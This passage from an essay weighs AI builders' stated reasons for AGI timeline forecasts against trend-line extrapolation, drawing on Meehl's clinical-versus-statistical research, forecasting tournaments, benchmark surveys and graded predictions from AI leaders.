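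His argument depends almost entirely on the trend in effective compute, and an outsider could have written most of it using Epoch AI's public estimates. Its weak point is the comparison to school ages, as it is for Amodei. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten made a similar complaint about a shorter version of the argument, which projects 1,000 to 10,000 times more effective compute by the end of the decade. The reader thought that predicting by tracing a trend line had a "pretty shaky track record" and doubted that "as smart as humans" was well defined.

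Julian Schrittwieser based his forecast on extrapolated trends, though he could have appealed to his own skill. He helped build AlphaGo and MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing systems, and later moved to Anthropic. In *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, a blog post from September 2025, he extended METR's time-horizon trend and the results of GDPval, OpenAI's test of real professional tasks. He predicted that models would work autonomously for full eight-hour days by the middle of 2026, and that at least one would match experts across many industries before the end of that year. He wrote that extending straight lines on graphs probably predicts the future better than most experts do, even experts in the subject.

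The first prediction can be reproduced from the trend. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours in August 2025. Reaching eight hours takes 1.8 doublings, or about ten months at the 170-day doubling time Greenblatt was using, which gives June 2026. Someone without any training experience would have reached the same month. The trend supports the direction, rate and date because Schrittwieser was forecasting the quantity that the chart measures. Builders rarely forecast the measured quantity itself, and his second prediction, about experts across many industries, leaves more to judgement.

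### Fifteen years of watching predictions

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, based his forecast on a "general intuition" rather than on curves or training craft. In *Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast* (October 2025), Patel asked him why he expected the decade of agents and not the year of agents. Karpathy said his intuition came from about 15 years of hearing people make predictions about AI and seeing how they turned out, and from working in both research and industry. He thought the remaining problems were tractable but difficult, and said "it just feels like a decade to me". Fortune reported that he also warned that companies were exaggerating what their agents could do.

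According to Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the agent Karpathy was forecasting is something like an employee or intern that a company would hire, which is a much more demanding standard than a chatbot that can use tools.

Karpathy is essentially correcting for other people's optimism. This is respectable forecasting, since knowing how often similar promises slipped helps in judging a new one. But he has had less feedback than 15 years suggests, because only ten-year forecasts from before late 2015 had come due by the time he spoke. Most of the predictions he has seen resolved must be shorter ones, or long ones made when nobody had much compute. The correction also needs updating as forecasters improve. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over the last 18 months, things company leaders expected in six months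 took six to 18. If the worst case, a factor of three, also applied to forecasts measured in years, Amodei's three years would become nine, which is close to Karpathy's decade.

Karpathy offered no calculation, so his forecast rests entirely on his experience. But the experience he cites is mostly of watching forecasts, which a historian of technology could acquire without training a model.

### Legg and Hassabis

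Shane Legg, DeepMind's co-founder and chief AGI scientist, has the oldest forecast. Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) reports that he expected human-level AI between 2025 and 2028, with a 90% range of 2018 to 2036, and that he began from the claim that computers doing 10^18 operations a second would be commonplace by 2020. In 2011 he described his forecast as a skewed bell curve (a log-normal distribution) with a peak in 2025 and a mean of 2028, which puts the even-odds point at about 2027. In 2023 he explained his reasoning to Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* and gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028.

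He got the idea around 2001, when he read Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He came to believe that compute and data would grow exponentially for decades. This would make algorithms that could use them more valuable, so people would look for such algorithms and probably find them. Better algorithms would in turn make compute and data more valuable and draw in more investment. He then worked out that in the 2020s it should be possible to train a model on much more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he expected big things to start happening around then.

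Nobody had trained a large language model in 2001, so the date can't have come from craft in training them. In this case we don't have to rely on the speaker's memory either, because the 2009 report already shows him arguing from computing speed. His date barely changed over more than twenty years of building AI systems. Perhaps the trend was right, or perhaps he became reluctant to change a date he had defended in public for so long.

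The date depends on a loose comparison with a human lifetime. Someone who hears and reads 20,000 words a day for 80 years takes in about 580 million words. By 2021, DeepMind's Gopher had been trained on several hundred times as much, two years before Legg told Patel that models were just getting past that point. He may also have been counting sight and sound, which would move the threshold later. In either case, the growth of data does not show that general intelligence arrives when a machine has been trained on more than a person takes in.

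Legg's more recent reasons do draw on inside experience. In *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg*, a December 2025 episode of Google DeepMind's podcast, he guessed that "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive things people typically can, was about two years away, but said it could be one or five. Models were still poor at learning over long periods and at reasoning about pictures, but he saw no fundamental blockers and said that the measurements were improving. He thought visual reasoning mostly needed the right kind of data, while continual learning needed new algorithms, perhaps a store of recent information that the system gradually trains into the model. A practised researcher is well placed to make these judgements. They reassure him that nothing stands in the way of his old forecast, but he did not derive its date from them.

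His colleague Demis Hassabis is harder to analyse. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, citing a Wall Street Journal profile, that he now expects AGI in two to three years, having said three to five earlier in 2026. He said "I'm updating nearer and nearer" but not what the updates were. If the older figure dates from the start of the year, the early end of his window has moved only from about 2029 to late 2028, while the late end has moved from 2031 to late 2029. So he seems to have become more certain that AGI won't take long, without expecting it much sooner. Kanchwala notes that other outlets give different earlier figures, so this comparison is uncertain.

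Private results could well explain the change. 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026) reports that Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day in August but remains its chair and still advises its leaders. The DeepMind Institute, an essay platform that he and Legg launched with a third director in September, gives no reason for the change either. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, quotes the launch essay as saying of the remaining gaps that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon". Because no ground is stated, we have none to remove from the forecast.

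Even these two colleagues disagree. Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Legg calls this "full AGI" and, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. He guesses minimal AGI will arrive around the end of 2027, which puts full AGI at the end of 2030 at the earliest, a year or more after Hassabis's window ends. Legg's figure is ten months older, and he may have changed it since.

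### Where skilled builders disagree

Different definitions of AGI explain many disagreements about dates, as Legg often points out, but not the gap between Amodei and Karpathy. Karpathy is forecasting an agent worth hiring as an intern, which he expects around 2035. Amodei is forecasting a country of geniuses, and his hunch is 2027 to early 2029. Amodei has the higher bar and the earlier date, so their forecasts would be even further apart if they agreed on a definition.

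Sutskever and Amodei are the closest thing to a fair comparison. Both were at OpenAI while it built GPT-2 and GPT-3, watched the same models improve, and concluded that the strategy was to build bigger systems. Amodei now forecasts one to three years and Sutskever 5 to 20. If builders could learn much about dates from training runs, two people who shared so much of that experience should have made closer forecasts.

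There are other possible explanations for the difference, but none of them involves craft. Sutskever spoke three months before Amodei and no longer had access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's internal results, whereas Amodei had seen what Anthropic was about to release. Sutskever and Karpathy both spoke before the models of 2026, and either may have revised his date. The forecasters' businesses also give them different incentives.

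The builders agree that the remaining problems can probably be solved. Sutskever thinks there is probably a way to match human learning, Karpathy calls the problems surmountable, Legg sees no fundamental blockers and Amodei is almost certain. Their shared experience of getting past obstacles could explain this agreement, but people who stayed in the field for fifteen or twenty years are also more likely than those who left to think its problems are solvable.

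### Reasons that builders don't give

The analysis so far relies on the reasons builders give, which may not be their real ones. It is also biased towards scaling curves, because a curve is easier to describe in an interview than tacit knowledge. A builder whose confidence comes from hundreds of training runs may still talk about compute when Patel asks for a reason. If craft barely appears in a transcript, taking it out will wrongly suggest that the forecast didn't need it.

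Builders sometimes leave out reasons on purpose. Sutskever said so outright, and Amodei told Patel at one point that he was making "much weaker claims here than I believe", to keep two questions separate. Competitors and investors listen to what both men say.

Builders' actions are a partial check on whether they believe their forecasts. Amodei explained how Anthropic decides how much compute to buy a year or two ahead. Its revenue had grown tenfold a year and stood at about $10 billion. If he assumed that this growth would continue, he would order a trillion dollars' worth of compute a year from the end of 2027, and if revenue then reached only $800 billion, the company would go bankrupt. So he buys much less. He says he is confident about the technology but unsure how fast customers will adopt it. That explanation is sensible, but someone who privately doubted the one-to-three-year date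 would buy the same way, so we can't infer from his orders whether he doubts it. They do show that he won't stake the company on both the technology and the revenue arriving on time.

Looking at what makes builders change their forecasts may be more useful. Amodei went from 50% to 90% as the scaling curves continued, which is decent evidence that the curves matter to him. Legg kept his date through two decades of hands-on work. Hassabis changed his within a year and did not explain why.

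The table sets each claim beside the ground its author gave for it. The last column separates direction, rate and date.

| Speaker | Claim | Stated ground | What the ground supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2026 | "Country of geniuses": 90% within ten years, even odds on one to three | Pre-training and RL curves; broader RL tasks will generalise | Direction well, rate partly; the early date is a judgement |
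| Sutskever, 2025 | Human-like learner in 5 to 20 years | People prove that a better way of learning exists; taste | Direction only |
| Altman, 2025 | Predictable gains as long as spending grows | Intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources | Direction and rate, but no date |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AGI plausible by 2027 | Growth in effective compute | Direction and rate; the date needs the school-age comparison |
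| Schrittwieser, 2025 | Eight-hour tasks by mid-2026 | METR's time-horizon trend | Direction, rate and date, on METR's kind of task |
| Karpathy, 2025 | Agent worth hiring in about ten years | Years of seeing how predictions turned out | Direction, and a loose date |
| Legg, 2001 to 2025 | Even odds of human-level AI by 2028 | Growth of compute and data; later, no blockers in sight | Direction and rate; the date needs the human-lifetime comparison |
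| Hassabis, 2026 | AGI in two to three years | None given | Nothing that outsiders can test |

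## How judgement and trend lines have scored

Most of the dates that AI builders give are still in the future, so nobody can score them yet. But forecasters have also made shorter-term predictions about AI, and enough of these can now be checked to compare judgement with extending a trend line. Psychologists began making this comparison in other fields in the 1940s.

### Clinicians against formulas

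In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. It collected about 20 studies in which experts and a formula predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a released prisoner would offend again. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. In a typical study of this kind, 14 counsellors predicted university students' first-year grades. They interviewed each student for 45 minutes and could also see the student's school grades, several aptitude tests and a four-page personal statement. The formula used only the school grades and one aptitude test, and it was more accurate than 11 of the 14 counsellors.

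William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), using 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly more accurate in a little under half of the studies and roughly equal to the clinicians in about as many, while the clinicians were more accurate in only eight. The clinicians' experience didn't change the pattern. Formulas do better partly because they always give the same answer for the same facts, whereas a counsellor may weigh a good interview differently when tired.

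Meehl allowed one exception, which psychologists call the broken leg. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. It is then sensible to drop the formula. But experts find such exceptions too often. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl, reviewed experiments in which clinicians saw the formula's answer and could override it. They generally did worse than if they had always kept the formula's answer.

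A builder who has used an unreleased model may, like the doctor, know a fact that will change the trend and that outsiders can't see. So a builder's departure from a trend line deserves more weight if it is based on a particular fact than if it is based on a general feeling that things are different now.

### Energy costs

The designers of Meehl's formulas could fit them to hundreds of students or prisoners whose outcomes were already known, but AI forecasters have only one history of the technology to work from. Jing Meng and colleagues (2021) faced the same limit in *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition*. They took six energy technologies for which experts had forecast costs in the past, made rival forecasts with formulas fitted to the data available at the time, and compared both with the actual costs in 2019.

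The formulas were of two types. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. At 20% per doubling, a tenfold rise in that total cuts cost to about 48% of its original level. This is a power law with no floor, the same form Kaplan's team fitted to loss and compute. Under Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, much as METR plots time horizons against release dates.

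The formulas forecast 2019 costs better than the experts did. Their ranges contained the true cost much more often, and their middle estimates were closer. The experts were also more confident, tending to give narrower ranges for 2030. But both methods underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng's team attributed this to structural change across the energy sector, where policies and markets had shifted in ways the earlier data didn't reflect.

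### A tournament that closed before ChatGPT

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the first scores from its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. They made forecasts and tried to persuade one another for four months, ending on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By 2025, events had settled 38 of the 172 questions.

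Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across those questions, and both were far better than a sample of the educated public. But the typical individual did not beat two very simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

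The institute looked at the probabilities that people had given to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress. The experts did clearly better than the superforecasters, although both groups underestimated the progress.

| Measure | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
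| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts in AI gave the actual outcome about two and a half times as much probability as forecasters with a proven general talent did. But four related measures are a small sample, and the experts were people who study AI, few of whom had probably trained frontier models.

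The tournament's headline result is also limited evidence about AI. The institute scored the two simple rules on all 38 questions together, and thinks they did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmark scores changed quickly between 2022 and 2025, so the no-change rule must have done very badly on them. The overall score doesn't show whether the trend rule beat the experts' 24.6%.

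Forecasters also underestimated the money going into AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the participants' forecasts implied that spending on the largest training runs would grow by 6 to 20% a year, while Epoch AI's range was 34 to 91%. Epoch now finds that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Over four years, that rate multiplies spending by about 150, while 20% annual growth only doubles it. Someone who knew only the recent history of training budgets could have forecast spending better than the panel did.

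The same participants were much too optimistic about green energy, so experts are not always too cautious about technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but they captured about 0.01 million.

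### Forecasting one year ahead

In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Respondents could also give an 80% range for each answer, and the last column of the table shows how many of those ranges contained the outcome.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing it |
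|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

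This is a good record. The medians were close on two benchmarks and not far off on two others, and respondents' ranges were about as wide as they should have been. The exception is Cybench, where the median was 20 points too low. Epoch AI picks out two mistakes in the explanations that a few dozen respondents gave. Some reasoned that the tasks sounded hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others wrongly expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, since a model that is good at hacking invites scrutiny. This is a broken-leg argument, a special reason to forecast below the trend line.

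The accurate forecast on FrontierMath deserves less credit than the table suggests. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median afterwards was about 10% too high, so the final figure mixes two groups that missed in opposite directions. Epoch's analysis used a more detailed argument but was no more accurate. It considered how many FrontierMath problems were at undergraduate, graduate and research level, concluded that models should soon manage most of the undergraduate and graduate problems, and gave 75% as a reasonable forecast, compared with an outcome of 40.7%.

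Extrapolating past growth badly underestimated revenue. The survey gave the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as $4.7 billion. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The starting figure was a few months out of date, which explains little of the error. Many respondents extrapolated growth of two- to threefold a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting point of about $6.4 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. Only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges contained the actual figure.

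A good forecasting record over one to three years is not much of a reason to prefer someone's date for advanced AI. Respondents who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later, and the small difference could easily be chance. Similarly, in the tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought AI or other threats would be by 2100.

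The respondents weren't typical builders either. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less, and AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. The analysis doesn't score people who work at AI companies separately.

### How *AI 2027* did in 2025

*AI 2027* faced a harder test because it described events month by month. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) calculated how fast reality had moved compared with the scenario. For example, OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in October, while the scenario had it reaching $500 billion in June. The rise took six months instead of two, so the pace was roughly a third of the scenario's.

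The group estimated that overall progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. Progress was especially slow on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue exceeded the prediction, reaching about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. The time-horizon result depends on which of the group's curves counts as the prediction. Progress was 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

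Their 65% also depends partly on how they averaged. They averaged by category because 7 of the 15 individual predictions concerned compute. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The group was open about its method, since it published its spreadsheet, but these differences show how much even the scoring depends on judgement.

At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's progression from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which was supposed to take up 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moved that to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. One measure the group had marked as behind was how much AI speeds up research on AI software, which *AI 2027* put at a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. But by November 2026, after METR's visit to Anthropic, the group put the speed-up at about 1.7, based on the evidence,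 and Mowshowitz considered events to be several months ahead of the scenario. Anyone who had slowed the rest of the scenario by a third, which is a kind of trend extrapolation, would have been wrong within a year.

### A year's growth in three weeks

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. LEAP asks the same people for forecasts every month. The paper's co-authors include Arvind Narayanan, who argued against deferring to insiders, and Philip Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters famous.

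AI results have twice overtaken the panel's forecasts almost immediately. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing. However, a commenter under the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems, so 33% means five solved, and that the four leading models had previously solved one each, three different problems in total.

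The other case is a cleaner comparison with a trend line. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest measured when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, at 3.1 hours.

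The median expert's forecast was what one would expect if time horizons were still doubling every seven months, METR's original, slower estimate. There are 8.4 months between 20 April and the end of December, which is 1.2 doublings at that pace, enough to take the horizon from 1.5 hours to 3.4. Doubling every four months would give 2.1 doublings and a horizon of 6.4 hours. The forecast's match with 3.4 may be a coincidence, since few panellists are likely to have done exactly this calculation.

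*METR Time Horizons* (2026), a public post on the forum LessWrong, had already pointed out that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The faster rate would give a horizon of 7.5 hours by the end of December. An outsider with METR's spreadsheet could therefore have made a much higher forecast than the panel's by extending only the more recent part of the trend line.

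Progress that spring outpaced even the faster trend line. At a four-month doubling time, 1.5 hours in April would become 3.1 hours in late August, but METR reported 3.1 hours in early May. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since about March, so in this case insiders knew something that would change the chart. METR's individual measurements are rough, though, so the difference between 3.1 and 3.4 hours means very little.

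Since May the question has become harder to settle. METR's older tasks have become too easy for newer models, and METR warns that its page is not a complete record of the most capable models. In August it still had no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. METR changed its tasks in November, so the latest results aren't strictly comparable with April's 1.5 hours. The panel's forecast of 3.4 hours already looks much too low, but the exact error can't be calculated.

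The panel's longer forecast is harder to defend. The median expert gave even odds that a model would reach eight hours at 80% success by 2030. That is about 1.4 doublings from the 3 hours 6 minutes reached in May 2026. At one doubling every seven months, a model would get there in early 2027, and at one every 131 days, around November 2026. So the median expert expected the trend to slow drastically. That could happen, because spending can't grow at its present rate for long, but the slowdown would have to start almost at once. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. In 2022 the superforecasters expected slower AI progress than the experts did, but they now expect faster progress.

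LEAP could help show whether builders forecast better than other people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 20 of the panel's 76 industry respondents work at leading AI companies. They make up about 6% of the whole panel, too few to move an overall median. The institute's accounts of these two surveys compare experts, superforecasters and the public, but give no separate result for those 20 people. A score for them alone would be more useful here than another general survey.

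### What builders got right and wrong

Without a panel of builders, the next best evidence is what prominent ones have said in public. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* collected several dozen predictions and graded those that had come due. Most of the graded predictions overestimated AI. Taylor warns of a selection effect, since people who expect something striking to happen next year are more likely to make striking predictions about it.

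In 2025 Amodei predicted that within three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". The six months ran out in September 2025, and in his review of the year Taylor graded the prediction "False in the relevant sense", because he didn't consider the number of lines a model writes a useful measure. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that the prediction had come true at Anthropic and at some of its customers, but he partly agreed with Taylor, calling the share of lines a very weak criterion. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), Anthropic has since reported in an October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

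Whether he was on time therefore depends on whose code counts. For some teams at Anthropic he may have been right. If the filing marks when the claim became true for the whole company, it took 18 months instead of six, which is the worst case in Todd's comparison of company leaders' predictions with events. If he meant everybody's code, the delay was longer still. This should have been an easy case for insider knowledge, because the period was short and he could look at his own company's software. He couldn't so easily see how quickly other people would start working the same way.

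Anthropic made a bigger prediction in the same year, that "powerful AI systems" would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. They would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every digital interface that a human worker uses, reason on their own through tasks lasting days or weeks, and interact with the physical world. The deadline is a few months away. Mathematics is well ahead of the other disciplines, since an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture in May. But Newsroom America reports that models in METR's November tests were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In February, Amodei's own hunch was 2027 to early 2029. Anthropic's prediction was probably too early, perhaps by a year or two, which is a much smaller error than most people would have expected in 2025.

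Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has moved his forecast back a year at a time. In 2024 he said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Taylor graded that as mostly false, while noting that models' uneven abilities make it hard to judge. In 2025 Musk said that AI smarter than any human at anything might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure". The second deadline is the end of this month.

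Builders have also been too cautious. OpenAI predicted in 2025 that AI would make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. Its own model then disproved a conjecture that mathematicians had worked on since 1946, which is hard to describe as very small, so the model was roughly two years ahead of the forecast. Models also reached eight-hour tasks sooner than Schrittwieser predicted. He took his date of mid-2026 straight from METR's chart, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and Mythos Preview reached at least 16 in the spring. Those figures are for 50% success. At 80% success, no model had reached four hours by May, so a stricter reading of "autonomously work for full days" would make him wrong.

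Schrittwieser's success fits the research that began with Meehl, since he applied a formula without trying to improve on it. He also picked a quantity that someone was going to measure. Amodei's and Anthropic's claims were about a state of the world, and people can disagree about whether it has been reached.

Counting hits and misses across builders would be misleading anyway, because bold forecasters miss more often than timid ones. The annual State of AI Report has graded its own predictions since 2018 and reports a score of 57%, based on 33 clear hits in 69 predictions and half credit for partial successes. Its editors say they could score well by predicting that nothing unusual happens. A no-change rule like that beat most of the experts in the 2022 tournament but would have been useless as a guide to AI.

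### When the line bends

The trend baseline's weakness is that somebody has to choose the trend. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon for the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 was at about five hours, and extending the trend from 2019 to 2025 gave a little under 20. She knew that recent progress might have been faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Five weeks later, METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a very wide range of uncertainty. Cotra also saw that Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. She decided her forecast was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours by December.

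Her approach was reasonable and her adjustment was in the right direction, but the same chart supports very different answers. Starting from five hours in late November 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives about 18 hours at the end of 2026. The 131-day doubling time that METR found for models since 2023 gives 42 hours, and the 89-day figure for models since 2024 gives 114. METR published the two faster figures in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), two weeks after her forecast. The calculation takes a minute, but a person has to judge whether the pace of the last two years will last.

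People have made good arguments that the trend could speed up or slow down. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a large share of training compute and could no longer expand so cheaply, which is close to Ord's argument. Greenblatt expected scaled-up RL to make progress unusually fast in 2025, and it didn't. Cotra now thinks horizons could shoot up because long projects are easier to divide than short tasks. A one-hour task is hard to split among several people, but a year-long software project is mostly a collection of shorter tasks, so agents that can reliably do two weeks of work might be able to carry on almost indefinitely by dividing projects up. She doubts this will fully work, because someone still has to divide up the work.

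The trend seems to have bent upward in late 2025. METR's assessment of Anthropic put progress since then at about twice the rate of the previous year and a half, so a forecaster who had fitted a line perfectly to March 2024 through October 2025 would have predicted only about half of what followed. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company told investors it "may imminently meet". She adds that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Just after a bend, there are very few data points on the new trend, and the forecast depends almost entirely on whether one extrapolates the new speed or the acceleration.

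Insiders ought to be most useful for spotting a break in a trend, because they may see it before anyone else does. Their public record on this is one miss, the talk in late 2024 that the age of scaling was over, and one hit, this year's reports from inside the companies that progress was speeding up. But those reports described a change that had already happened there, which is much easier than predicting the next one.
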